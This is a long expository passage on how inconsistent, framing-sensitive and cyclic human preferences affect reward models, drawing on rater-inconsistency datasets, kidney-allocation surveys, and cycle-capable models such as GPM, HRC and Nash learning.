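
Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, so it can stay almost the same while the gap between the preferred and rejected answers' scores shrinks. In Wu's experiment, the average gap halved when 16.3% of the labels were wrong for the smaller model and when 32.6% were wrong for the larger one.

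The effect of wrong labels also depends on which pairs have them. Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps removed nearly all of the signal, while reversing those on the 30% with the largest gaps left most of it intact. If wording or fatigue mainly affects close decisions, assuming that errors are random will understate the damage.

Wu then used the reward models to select answers. For each of 200 prompts, a language model wrote 64 answers and a reward model picked the one it scored highest. Wu judged the selected answers with a reward model trained on the unaltered data. The benefit of selection shrank as the share of wrong labels grew. At 50%, the selected answers were no better than random ones, as expected, because labels that are wrong half the time contain no information about preferences. But the reward model trained on those labels still gave its selected answers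 higher scores as the number of candidates grew, so its own scores didn't reveal this failure. The judging model was trained on the same dataset, so this test doesn't show whether people would have liked the answers.

### Inconsistent ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

Random reversals are a simplified version of human inconsistency. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for actual human inconsistency in two public datasets, both of which contain ratings of single items instead of pairwise choices. In PRISM, people scored AI answers, and in PluriHarms, people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100.

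PRISM includes 683 cases where the same person rated two nearly identical exchanges. In 20% of these cases, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54.

Ghafouri and colleagues think the first person probably had no real opinion about a routine greeting, while the second may have been weighing real considerations, seeing the answer as balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. They examined 44 cases in which a person's ratings of the same exchange differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 as cases of no opinion and 14 as cases where the person built a judgement on the spot. Most cases about values fell into the second group, where many fairness judgements probably belong too. However, the researchers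 classified the cases from the content and the scores, without asking the raters what they had been thinking.

PluriHarms compared three pairs of prompts that had the same meaning but different wording. A person's two ratings of a pair differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than 30 points in 17%. One person rated a request for help with disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 in one wording and 0 in the other. Because the comparison used only three pairs, these percentages may not apply to other topics.

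When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of the prompts in PluriHarms. The more consistent half of the raters also rated harm about 13 points higher on average. They conclude that inconsistency biases the results towards leniency rather than averaging out.

Inconsistency may not account for the full 18.6%, because even removing raters at random would flip some close majorities. Removing inconsistent raters could also remove people with more lenient views. If a person rates every dangerous prompt between 90 and 100, their ratings can never differ by 15 points, so they will look consistent partly because they are strict. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent raters produces better reward models.

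The results also don't show how often people would reverse a pairwise choice. A rater who scores more generously on some days might still pick the same answer from each pair. To measure reversals, researchers would need to repeat the comparisons, as Birnbaum did with gambles.

### Training raters to fit the model

Some researchers see the influence of the interface as useful. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tried to make people's choices match the formula that a learning algorithm assumes. Their participants compared short routes taken by a vehicle in a simple game, where the vehicle lost a point for moving, gained a point for a coin and gained 50 for reaching the goal.

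People can reasonably judge a vehicle's route in different ways. One formula counts the points earned along the route, and another measures regret, which is how far the vehicle's decisions fell short of the best available ones. A route that collects a coin but heads away from the goal might rate better than another route by points but worse by regret.

The researchers tried three ways to steer people towards a chosen formula:

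- Showing participants the relevant totals made their choices follow either formula closely. This works only if the developer already knows the correct points, so it was a test of what is possible.
- Training participants to use one formula also worked well in the game they had trained on. In a follow-up experiment with a new game, it had no such effect, perhaps because the participants were tired.
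- Changing only the question moved choices towards the intended formula, but the effect was significant for some formulas and settings and not for others.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues aim to change how people express their goals without changing the goals. They argue that no formula will describe people perfectly, and that a developer may prefer one that needs less data or is easier to compute with. If raters' answers follow the same formula that the algorithm uses, the algorithm can interpret them correctly.

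In the game, the researchers had set the points, so they could check which formula recovered them, but fairness has no known scores to check against. Suppose a developer tells raters to give each bonus split a mark out of ten and always choose the one with the higher mark. If the marks stay fixed, the choices will contain no cycles and a single score can represent their order. But the instructions would have produced that result, so it wouldn't show that the raters' judgements already fitted a single score. A developer who wants to know whether they do should first collect comparisons without such instructions.

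### Whether a reward model should learn framing effects

Developers need a way to separate relevant context from framing. In the bonus case, Luis's reason for not covering a shift is context, while describing the split based on need as his gain or Dana's loss is framing. The difference between a wage cut and a lost bonus is harder to classify, since the words may imply different promises.

A developer can show raters both versions and ask whether the difference should affect the verdict. If they point to a broken promise, the developer should add the promise to the prompt as recorded context. If they say both versions deserve the same verdict, the original difference was probably framing. However, seeing both versions is itself a joint evaluation and may change what raters think.

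Reproducing framing effects can be defensible even when raters can't justify them. *The Construction of Preference*, a review of research on preference reversals, argues that people often construct preferences while answering, instead of reporting ones they already had. If so, there may be no verdict independent of wording for a reward model to recover, and removing the effect would mean replacing what people said with the developer's own view. Some uses also require reproducing the effect. For example, a manager who wants to predict how staff will react to an announcement needs a model that takes its wording into account.

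Ghafouri and colleagues think a model shouldn't learn variation in annotators' judgements that is caused only by surface wording or the order of presentation. They accept that other variation can be informative, for example when an annotator weighs different legitimate considerations on different occasions. If a model learned the effects of wording, a manager could win its approval for a pay cut by describing part of the wage as a bonus and then asking about withdrawing the bonus.

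Their view is more convincing when the assistant has to recommend what is fair, since two workers in the same position shouldn't be treated differently because their managers worded their prompts differently. But a developer who wants to remove the effect of wording still has to decide how to combine the conflicting answers, and the majority verdict would depend on the mix of wordings, just as it depends on the mix of situations when those are pooled. If the developer treated the pay cut and the small raise as the same case and sampled them equally, 42% of answers would call the company's decision unfair. If three-quarters of the sample described a pay cut, 52% would.

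## Surveys asking people to choose who receives a scarce resource

Surveys about kidney transplants resemble the way developers train reward models more closely than many of the experiments described so far, in which people had their own money at stake or judged one option at a time. In these surveys, raters with nothing to gain compare two patients who need the same kidney, and researchers fit scores to the choices so that a program can rank patients. The patients are fictional, but transplant organisations make real decisions of this kind, some with the help of algorithms.

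### From survey answers to a kidney exchange

A kidney exchange serves patients who each have a willing donor with an incompatible kidney. An algorithm looks for groups of patients who can swap donors. Several sets of swaps may allow the same number of transplants, so the exchange needs a way to choose between them. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, used people's comparisons to break these ties.

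The researchers first asked 100 people which facts about a patient ought to count. The most common answers were age, behaviour that affects health, and general health. They gave each of these attributes two possible values, making eight possible patients. In the main survey, 289 people each judged all 28 pairs of patients, for a total of 8,092 comparisons. The table shows how often people chose each of the patients and the strength that the Bradley-Terry model assigned to them.

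| Age | Alcohol before diagnosis | Other health | Chosen | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 drink a month | Healthy | 94.0% | 1.000 |
| 30 | 1 drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 76.8% | 0.236 |
| 30 | 5 drinks a day | Healthy | 63.3% | 0.103 |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | Healthy | 56.1% | 0.070 |
| 30 | 5 drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 43.5% | 0.036 |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 36.3% | 0.024 |
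| 70 | 5 drinks a day | Healthy | 23.6% | 0.011 |
| 70 | 5 drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 6.4% | 0.003 |

These strengths predict that 81% of people would choose the first patient over the second, since 1/(1 + 0.236) = 0.81.

Freedman and colleagues tested the strengths in simulations of a kidney exchange over five years. The exchange matched patients like the one in the top row nearly twice as often as patients like the one in the bottom row. When the researchers replaced the strengths with evenly spaced numbers in the same order, the results barely changed. Errors in the size of the gaps between scores can distort an AI assistant's behaviour but would do little harm here. A cycle would be a bigger problem because it leaves the order itself in doubt.

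### Counting each person's cycles

Because every participant judged every pair, researchers could count the cycles in each person's answers. Eight patients form 56 sets of three. A set contains a cycle unless one patient beats both of the others. A patient who wins w comparisons beats both of the others in w(w − 1)/2 sets, so

number of cycles = 56 − the sum of w(w − 1)/2 over all eight patients

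Eight patients form 56 possible groups of three. The number of groups whose members beat one another in a cycle is 56 minus the sum of w(w − 1)/2 over all the patients, where w is a patient's number of wins. Someone with a consistent ranking gives the patients 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins, so the sum is 56 and there are no cycles. If three patients in the middle of the ranking beat one another in a cycle, the wins are 7, 6, 4, 4, 4, 2, 1 and 0, so the sum is 55 and there is one cycle. The maximum is 20 cycles, and tossing a coin for every pair would produce 14 on average.

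But 14 is a misleading benchmark for this survey. In 19 of the 28 pairs, one patient is better on at least one attribute and no worse on the others, if being younger, drinking less and having no cancer count as better. A participant who always chose that patient and tossed a coin for the other nine pairs would produce only 3.5 cycles on average and never more than eight. A participant with three or four cycles would therefore look consistent compared with the benchmark of 14, but might have no preference in any of those nine pairs.

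Mistakes would also affect the count. A participant with a firm ranking who clicked the wrong patient in one pair out of ten would produce about five cycles on average. Freedman and colleagues asked about each pair only once, so their data can't distinguish mistakes from circular preferences as Birnbaum's repeated questions can.

Freedman and colleagues don't report how many cycles each person's answers contained. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) reuses the data to compare people with language models, but it uses how often the group as a whole chose each patient. Anyone with the original answers could count each person's cycles with the formula above.

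### Asking the same question for two weeks

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested whether people give the same answer when they see the same two patients again. Participants completed up to ten sessions over two weeks and judged 60 pairs in each. Six of the pairs came up in every session, three designed to have a clear answer and three to divide opinion. The researchers switched the patients' positions on the screen and changed the order of the attributes to make the repeats harder to recognise.

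Stability is the share of a person's answers that favoured the patient they chose more often, so it can't fall below 50%. The table shows the results for the 52 people analysed in the larger of two studies, where the repeated pairs appeared twice per session.

| Pair | How all answers split | Average stability | Median time to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three clear pairs | At least 99% for one patient | 99.0–99.6% | 5–6 seconds |
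| Contested pair A | 63% to 37% | 85.8% | 7 seconds |
| Contested pair B | 53% to 47% | 86.4% | 7 seconds |
| Contested pair C | 72% to 28% | 87.9% | 6 seconds |

In pair B, one patient would gain 10 years of life, had one elderly dependent and had waited five years. The other would gain 20 years, had no dependents and had waited three years. They also differed in weight and in how many hours they could work after the transplant.

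Given these figures, a person asked twice about a contested pair would give different answers about a fifth of the time. Of the 52 people, 47 changed their answer to at least one of the six pairs. In the smaller study, with 19 people, the one pair that clearly divided opinion had a stability of 90%.

Boerstler and colleagues fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each participant's answers, and found that people changed their minds more often when their own fitted scores for the two patients were close together. The number of differences between the patients doesn't explain the instability, because the patients in one of the clear pairs differed on all five attributes, as in the contested pairs, and stability was still 99%.

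The Bradley-Terry model predicts that raters will sometimes change their answers even if their score for each patient stays fixed. For example, a rater whose scores for two patients differ by 1.8 will choose the higher-scoring patient 86% of the time. Changed answers make the scores harder to estimate, but they don't show that a single score per patient is too limited.

Boerstler and colleagues also looked for changes in how people decided. They trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions for all possible pairs of patients. In the larger study, models from different sessions with the same person agreed 80% of the time on average, compared with 73% for models of different people. For simulated participants, who followed a fixed rule with no random variation, models of their sessions agreed 89% of the time. Boerstler and colleagues take the gap between 80%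 and 89% as evidence that people changed their way of deciding. But someone who scored patients the same way every time and chose with some randomness would also produce models that agree less often, so the gap could exist even if nobody changed their rule.

### Weights that change from case to case

In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the public to learn how people reach these decisions. Each participant compared three pairs of patients and explained their reasoning. Two were contested pairs from Boerstler and colleagues' study, and the researchers built the other around two attributes that the participant had called relevant.

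Researchers often model such decisions with a linear score, a weighted sum of the attributes. Half of the participants described reasoning that doesn't fit this model. For example, one thought it mattered whether a patient had dependents, but not whether there were one or two, because losing a parent causes enormous suffering either way. Some paid attention to waiting time only once it reached about five years. Others counted only young dependents.

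Keswani and colleagues are right that a linear score misses these patterns, but a more flexible single score can represent them because they depend only on facts about one patient. The score could rise by the same amount whether a patient has one dependent or several, or stay flat until the fifth year of waiting. Reward models built from language models aren't limited to weighted sums, so they could learn such rules from enough examples.

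Other participants used rules that depend on both patients. One went by years of life gained, unless the patients were close on that, and then looked at dependents. Suppose "close" means a difference of five years or less:

| Patient | Years of life gained | Dependents |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 |
| B | 15 | 1 |
| C | 20 | 0 |

Patients A and B are only a few years apart, so the rule chooses A, who has more dependents. It chooses B over C for the same reason. But A and C differ by ten years, so the rule chooses C over A, and the three choices form a cycle. Giving each patient a single score cannot reproduce these choices. Tversky proposed the same mechanism for choices between gambles.

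The interviews included too few comparisons to show whether this participant would choose in a cycle. Freedman and colleagues' survey couldn't show it either, because each attribute had only two values. Every difference in age was 40 years, so there were no small differences to ignore. Even if those data contained almost no cycles, people might still choose in cycles when attributes vary more finely.

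Another participant reported giving waiting time more weight in pair B than in pair A because the patients in pair B were closer on dependents and years of life. A single score also can't represent a weight that changes with the other patient in the pair. But the patients in pair B were further apart on years of life, differing by ten years rather than five, and the difference in dependents was one in both pairs. The participant may have changed the weight for some other reason, or not changed it at all. As with Wu's swapped answers, people's explanations are uncertain evidence of how they chose.

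### When people would rather toss a coin

Most of these surveys required participants to choose a patient. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked two groups 15 questions about which patient should receive a kidney. The 60 people in the first group had to choose a patient, while the 62 in the second could also answer "flip a coin". The second group gave that answer 275 times out of 930, or 30%.

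A common assumption is that people who can't decide see the two options as equal. If so, counting each coin flip as half a vote for each patient should give the same result as forcing everyone to choose. McElfresh and colleagues rejected this assumption, and also rejected the idea that ignoring the coin flips would give the same result:

| How the answers were collected or counted | For the more popular patient | For the other patient |
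|---|---|---|
| Everyone had to choose | 83% | 17% |
| Coin flips ignored | 89% | 11% |
| Coin flips counted as half a vote each | 77% | 23% |

If the two groups were otherwise alike, the forced-choice result implies that about 71% of the coin-flip answers would have become votes for the more popular patient. Many people who would rather not decide therefore still favour one patient when they have to choose.

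McElfresh and colleagues describe two patients who need a kidney and are identical except that one has three alcoholic drinks a week and the other has four. When participants had to choose, they overwhelmingly chose the patient who drank less. When they could flip a coin instead, most preferred to do so. An assistant trained on the forced choices would learn to favour the lighter drinker, although most participants thought chance should decide who got the kidney.

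One of McElfresh and colleagues' formulas shows how this can happen. Let d be the difference in value between the two patients, and λ a threshold that sets how large the difference must be before the person wants to decide. Then

probability of flipping a coin = e^λ / (e^λ + e^d + e^(−d))

With d = 1 and λ = 1.5, the person flips a coin 59% of the time. If they must reconsider until they choose a patient, they pick the better one 88% of the time. An ordinary reward model fitted to those choices gives the patients scores 2 points apart, which don't reflect the person's wish to flip a coin.

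In a second survey, 132 people judged 40 pairs each with the coin option available, and 26 never used it. The researchers compared several explanations for the other 106 people's use of the coin. The best fit for 29 of them was that they flipped a coin when the patients were nearly equal, and for 22 it was that they did so when both patients seemed deserving. A neural network, which does not explain the indecision, fitted best for 30.

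The explanation based on conflict wasn't the best fit for any participant. But the researchers defined conflict narrowly, so that a person would be decisive only if one patient was sufficiently better on every attribute. The result is evidence against that formula, but weaker evidence about whether people feel torn.

### What forced answers do to the scores

Flanigan and Si coded the transcripts of Keswani and colleagues' interviews, by hand and with a language model, for signs of indecision such as going back and forth, correcting oneself and calling the decision difficult. Of the 20 participants, 18 showed at least one sign, and 8 showed signs on two or more of the three pairs. One participant chose a patient but added, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." These figures probably overstate how common indecision is in ordinary comparisons, because the interviewers had chosen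 difficult cases and asked people to think aloud.

Flanigan and Si then used simulations to estimate how much value is lost when people are forced to answer. Each simulated person had fixed weights for five attributes and was conflicted or indifferent about some of the choices. Flanigan and Si learned a rule from the answers, assuming that all of them followed the Bradley-Terry model. The table shows how much value the learned rule lost, as a share of the value at stake, for each way people dealt with indecision.

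| What the person does when undecided | Average loss | Loss in the worst decision |
|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Follows their most important attribute that favours one side | 1.1% | 17% |
| Chooses the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

Average losses were small even though the estimated weights were off by 14–24% of the largest possible error. This may be acceptable for everyday requests, but it is less reassuring for allocating kidneys, where a bad decision in a rare case could lead to someone's death.

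In simulations, letting people report indecision also made the learned weights more accurate. With a moderate amount of indecision, the error after 100 questions was 0.014 on a scale from 0 to 2. When people had to choose, it was 0.16, even if they followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly. "I can't decide" is informative because it often means that the two candidates are nearly balanced, which rules out many possible weights. Dropping the undecided answers was worse than forcing a choice, with an error of 0.34. Asking people whether they were conflicted or indifferent added almost nothing. However, the simulated people reported indecision according to the same formula that the learner used, and real people may be less predictable.

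Dickerson and colleagues trained four small language models on 3,960 real answers from McElfresh and colleagues' second survey, including the coin flips. None of the models expressed indecision before training. Afterwards they often did, but more than 60% of their coin flips were for cases where the person had chosen a patient, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped a coin. Some of these errors were unavoidable, because the prompts described the patients but not the person answering, and people differed greatly in how often they flipped a coin.

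### Why people change their answers

Carelessness can explain only a small part of the instability in Boerstler and colleagues' study. Participants gave their less common answer to the clear pairs at most 1% of the time. Random clicking on 2% of all pairs would account for those answers, but would lower stability on the contested pairs by only about one point. Participants in the larger study also had to confirm each choice, and went back to change it less than 2% of the time. On the contested pairs, they took longer over answers that went against their usual choice. In pair B, for example, those answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 for the usual choice.

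Some participants may have had no preference. Someone who answered the same pair 20 times by tossing a coin would have an average stability of 59%, and a few participants had a stability that low. But most of those who changed their answers to a contested pair had a stability of at least 70%, so they leaned towards one patient. Boerstler and colleagues also point out that the choice matters to the patients even if a rater is indifferent between them, so an assistant shouldn't treat it as unimportant.

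A weak preference is hard to distinguish from a conflict between values, because both can produce slow answers that change from day to day. Researchers could test for the difference by slightly strengthening one patient's case, for example by adding a year to the life they would gain. A rater who saw the patients as equal should then choose that patient consistently. A rater torn between saving more years of life and helping someone with a dependent might keep changing their answer, because one extra year doesn't settle which value matters more.

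People may also fill in missing facts differently each time. Four of Keswani and colleagues' participants wanted more information before making a firm judgement, and some said it might change their decision. The descriptions gave the number of dependents but not their ages. A rater who imagines a small child on Monday and a teenager on Thursday could choose different patients without changing their values, and the researcher wouldn't know about this hidden context. Earlier pairs in the session could similarly change the choices of a rater with an inseparable priority, such as sharing kidneys evenly between the old and the young.

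Raters may also have changed their answers because the researchers reordered the attributes between repeats. To separate these explanations, the researchers could keep the layout fixed for some participants and state the dependents' ages for others. If answers to the contested pairs became more stable only when the ages were given, the original descriptions had left out something raters were using to decide.

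## Cycles in AI preference datasets, and models trained to allow them

Unlike Freedman and colleagues' kidney survey, datasets for training AI rarely allow researchers to count cycles. To reveal a cycle, a dataset needs at least three answers to the same prompt and a judgement on each pair, but many contain only one pair per prompt.

Even a dataset with several answers per prompt may be unable to show a cycle. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) compiles 1.3 million human judgements on answers to about 300,000 questions. Most of these judgements come from votes on websites such as Reddit, where one comment counts as preferred to another if it was posted later and still has a higher vote score. If comment A is later and higher-scoring than B, and B than C, then A must be later and higher-scoring than C, so these vote-based judgements can't contain a cycle, whatever the voters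 thought.

### Counts from human raters

In *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing*, Hui and Berberich (2017) counted cycles in a related task. Online workers saw a search query and two web pages, and chose the more relevant page. There were 12 queries with 12 pages each, giving 66 pairs and 220 sets of three pages per query. At least three workers judged each pair, and the majority decided the result. In one version workers had to choose a page, while in the other they could call the two equivalent.

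| | Sets of three per query | Transitive |
|---|---|---|
| Workers had to choose | 220 | 96% |
| Ties allowed, all sets | 220 | 75% |
| – sets with no tie | 47 | 98% |
| – sets with one tie | 108 | 90% |
| – sets with two or three ties | 65 | 32% |

When workers had to choose, 4% of sets were cycles, since every set that wasn't transitive was a cycle. Tossing a coin for each pair would have produced 25%.

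The 75% result is better than it looks because most of the failures weren't cycles. In about four-fifths of them, page A tied with B and B tied with C, but A beat C. A single score per page can explain this pattern if workers report a tie whenever two scores are close. For example, if the scores are 0, 0.6 and 1.2 and workers call any gap below 1 a tie, they will report a difference only between the first and last pages. Only 2% of the sets without ties were cycles.

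The low count is weak evidence about close decisions. For each query, Hui and Berberich picked four pages that experts had graded highly relevant, four graded relevant and four graded irrelevant. Workers who followed these grades and chose at random between pages with the same grade would have produced cycles in only 3 of the 220 sets on average, or 1.4%. Hui and Berberich also excluded workers who got fewer than 70% of test questions right according to the expert grades, which favours people whose choices fit a ranking.

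These results also combine answers from different workers, so they can't show whether any one person had circular preferences. Hui and Berberich cite an earlier study in which trained judges compared all the pairs themselves, and 99% of the sets were transitive. But relevance to a search query has a more widely agreed standard than fairness, so neither figure is a good estimate for judgements about bonuses.

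### Counts from AI judges

Developers often use language models in place of human raters. Jahan and colleagues tested three of these AI judges on questions with at least three answers. GPT-4o's judgements violated transitivity in 4.7% of cases, Llama-4's in 12.2% and Gemini-2.5's in 15.3%. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) reviews earlier work and describes such violations as common and more frequent among weaker judges, so newer models may produce fewer.

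Some studies count prompts that contain any cycle, which gives much higher figures. A prompt with ten answers has 120 sets of three, so if 4% of them were cycles, it would have about five cycles on average. In *Back to Blackwell* (2026), an AI judge compared answers to 100 prompts using a checklist, and cycles were frequent when there were enough answers per prompt. Having the judge consider one checklist item at a time reduced cycles but didn't eliminate them.

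These counts are evidence about language models, not people. They matter for training because a reward model fitted to an AI judge's choices also learns from that judge's inconsistencies. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested whether such inconsistencies are just random variation around one ranking. Its datasets include Moral Machine, which asks whom a self-driving car should spare in an accident. The study rejected random variation as an explanation for nearly every combination of model and dataset, even after controlling for the order and labels of the options. Several rankings predicted the models' choices better than one did.

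### How a model can represent a cycle

The simplest general pairwise model reads the prompt and both answers together and predicts the winner. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) identifies two drawbacks. The prediction can depend on which answer comes first, and the number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of answers. To compare 64 answers with one another, the model must run 2,016 times, whereas an ordinary reward model needs only 64 scores.

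Their alternative, the General Preference Model (GPM), gives each answer a position instead of a score. Suppose the three bonus splits lie on a circle, 120 degrees apart:

| | Angle | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0° | 1 | 0 |
| Need | 120° | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Effort | 240° | −0.5 | −0.87 |

The log-odds that option 1 beats option 2 are

a₁b₂ − b₁a₂

For equal over need, this gives 1 × 0.87 − 0 × (−0.5) = 0.87, or a probability of 70%. The formula gives the same result for need over effort and for effort over equal, so the predicted preferences form a cycle. It is also skew-symmetric, meaning that swapping the two options only changes the sign of the result, so the order of the answers can't affect the prediction.

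Ordinary scores are the special case where b is 1 for every option. The formula then becomes a₁ − a₂, the difference between two scores. The options lie on a straight line instead of a circle, so they cannot form a cycle.

More coordinates allow more complicated patterns. Zhang and colleagues prove that 2k coordinates per answer are enough to represent any pattern of log-odds among k answers. In their experiments, they used two to eight coordinates, which a language model calculates from the text of the prompt and the answer.

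A pairwise model is also less affected by which pairs developers collect most often. When raters compared the effort split with the equal split only a tenth as often as the other pairs, the best-fitting scores ranked the equal split first. With enough data on each pair, a general pairwise model would still predict 70% for all three pairs.

But a model that allows cycles can fit the data closely even when raters' preferences aren't circular. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that when raters give more attention to some pairs than others, a single score for each option generally can't reproduce their choices. For example, suppose a rater values the equal split at 2, the need split at 1 and the effort split at 0, but gives half as much attention to comparing equal with effort. If this halves the log-odds for that pair, the rater chooses the higher-valued split 73% of the time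 in every pair. Scores that match the other two pairs would predict 88% for equal over effort. A general pairwise model would fit all three percentages, but it would treat the lapse in attention as part of the rater's preference. The paper also shows that the comparisons alone can't separate what raters value from how much attention they gave, so changing the reward model can't solve this without further assumptions.

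### Tests on artificial cycles

Zhang and colleagues compared GPM with a Bradley-Terry model on four small datasets of cyclic preferences, each with 216 to 363 examples. GPM predicted 100% of the choices correctly, while the Bradley-Terry model predicted between 50% and 63%, which they describe as similar to random guessing. But a ranking can agree with at most two of the three choices in a cycle, so a model that gives each response a single score could reach at most 67% on a test that includes all three.

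No rater had expressed these cyclic preferences. The researchers constructed them from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which an AI system rated answers separately for honesty, helpfulness and other qualities. They looked for sets of three answers whose ratings would form a cycle if the criterion changed from one pair to the next. The following ratings would qualify:

| | Honesty | Helpfulness | Total |
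|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Answer B | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Answer C | 5 | 4 | 9 |

In the cycle used to test GPM, response A beats B on honesty, B beats C on helpfulness, and C beats A on honesty. Each criterion on its own gives a consistent ranking, so the cycle exists only because the researchers switched criteria between comparisons. People who judge by whichever feature differs most might also switch criteria. The test shows that GPM can learn such cycles, but not whether they occur in people's choices.

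GPM also did better than Bradley-Terry on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models can pick the better of two answers. It scored 82.3% against 74.9% with a small base language model, and 91.9% against 90.6% with a larger one. Each test case is a separate pair, so a model that gives each answer a single number could in principle get them all right. The improvement therefore can't come from representing cycles in the test. Giving each answer several numbers may have made the training data easier to learn from.

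The benefits were less clear when the researchers used these models to train an assistant. In all 12 comparisons with otherwise identical training, an AI judge preferred the GPM-trained assistant's answers more often than the Bradley-Terry-trained assistant's. But the GPM-trained assistant also wrote longer answers in all 12, and when the researchers corrected for length, the Bradley-Terry-trained assistant did better in 10.

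### Separating the score from the cycle

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, point out a weakness in GPM. Suppose raters' preferences among the three bonus splits form the usual cycle, but they prefer a fourth proposal to all three, such as letting Dana and Luis agree on a split themselves. On the circle, an option beats only those less than half a turn ahead of it. The three splits are spread around the whole circle, so the fourth proposal cannot beat them all, wherever it is placed.

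Using four coordinates instead of two solves this case. But Huang and colleagues prove that for any fixed number of coordinates, some more complicated cycle cannot be represented together with an option that beats everything in it.

Their Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model (HRC) gives each answer both a score and a position:

log-odds = (difference between scores) + (product of positions)

On a circle of radius 1, the product of two positions is always between −1 and 1. If the fourth proposal scores 2 points higher than each split, its log-odds of winning are at least 1, so it beats each split at least 73% of the time. The three splits can have equal scores and still form their cycle.

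Huang and colleagues tested this on artificial data that included three answers in a cycle and a fourth that beat them all. As in the earlier tests, they constructed the cycles from UltraFeedback. Both models first learned which answer was best, which raised accuracy from about 50% to 75%, and then learned the cycle. HRC learned the best answer faster and reached a higher final accuracy than GPM with four coordinates.

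On RewardBench 2, a harder benchmark with four candidate answers per question, the gains were small:

| Base model | Bradley-Terry | Best GPM | Best HRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 55.9% | 56.4% | 57.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1% | 70.1% | 71.0% |

Minor design choices changed the results by similar amounts. For example, with the larger base model, removing the limit on the size of the positions from one version of HRC raised its score from 70.7% to 71.3%, higher than any complete version with that base. Huang and colleagues emphasise HRC's results on questions with several equally good answers, where it scored 74.5% with the larger model, against 73.5% for both rivals. All the percentages they give for this category are multiples of 1/102, so the difference appears to be a single question.

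The split between score and cycle isn't complete in practice either. It relies on the positions averaging zero, but in one trained model their average was far from zero. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the cyclic part may therefore contain some of the ordinary ranking. The size of the cyclic part doesn't measure how circular the raters' preferences were.

Some of the best results from training assistants with HRC came from giving the cyclic part less weight at first. In the first round of training, the score counted double and the cyclic part didn't count at all. By the third and last round, the cyclic part still had only 42% of its normal weight. With the smaller base model, this schedule raised the assistant's best length-corrected win rate to 44.75%, 1.75 points higher than with constant weights. The schedule also gave the score more weight, so the gain doesn't show that representing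 cycles helped.

### Choosing an answer when preferences are circular

When preferences form a cycle, every answer loses to another, so predicting the preferences correctly doesn't determine which answer an assistant should give. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) treats the choice as a game between two policies. Each proposes an answer, and a policy's payoff is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers its answer. The Nash policy is the one with the best worst-case payoff. Because both policies have the same options, it wins at least half the time against any rival.

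Suppose raters choose an equal split over a split by need, need over effort, and effort over equal, each 70% of the time. An assistant that always proposes the equal split loses 70% of the time to a rival that always proposes the effort split. The Nash policy is to propose each split a third of the time. Against a rival that always proposes the equal split, this policy wins 50% of the time when it also proposes the equal split, 30% when it proposes the need split and 70% when it proposes the effort split, for an average of 50%. The average is the same against a rival that always proposes either of the other splits.

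Munos and colleagues argue that such a mixture reflects the diversity of people's preferences better than a reward model does. In their example, there are three types of people whose combined preferences form a cycle. If the first type makes up 32% of the population and the other two 34% each, reward-based training without a penalty for drift always gives answer 1. If the first type rises to 35% and the others fall to 32.5% each, it always gives answer 2. The Nash policy barely changes:

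| Share of the first type | Reward-based training | Nash policy (answers 1, 2 and 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 32% | Always answer 1 | 34%, 34%, 32% |
| 35% | Always answer 2 | 32.5%, 32.5%, 35% |

However, the proportions in a Nash policy don't measure how fair people think each option is. Suppose raters choose the equal split over the need split 60% of the time, need over effort 70%, and effort over equal 80%. The need and effort splits both win 55% of their comparisons on average, but the Nash policy proposes the need split 50% of the time and the effort split only 17%. In a cycle of three, each option's proportion depends on the winning margin between the other two, and is proportional to it. The effort split gets the smallest proportion because equal beats need by the smallest margin.

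### Whether a random choice is fair

People sometimes accept chance as a fair way to decide, as with the coin flips in McElfresh and colleagues' kidney survey and the fair lotteries that Shor mentions. The survey's participants knew that a coin would decide. But if an assistant picks its answer at random, a manager who asks it how to divide a bonus would probably see one proposal with reasons for it and take it as the assistant's judgement. The assistant might recommend a different split in another office with exactly the same facts. Someone who cares about equal treatment would object to this, but the raters' comparisons of single cases wouldn't reveal that objection.

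A manager who wants to favour Dana could also exploit the randomness by asking until the assistant proposes the effort split. With a one-in-three chance each time, she has an 87% chance of seeing it within five attempts.

Random choice is also easier to defend for a kidney, which nobody can divide, than for money. Choosing each of the three splits a third of the time gives Dana and Luis $500 each on average, while the equal split gives them $500 each with certainty. Someone who considers the average result fair therefore has a reason to choose the equal split.

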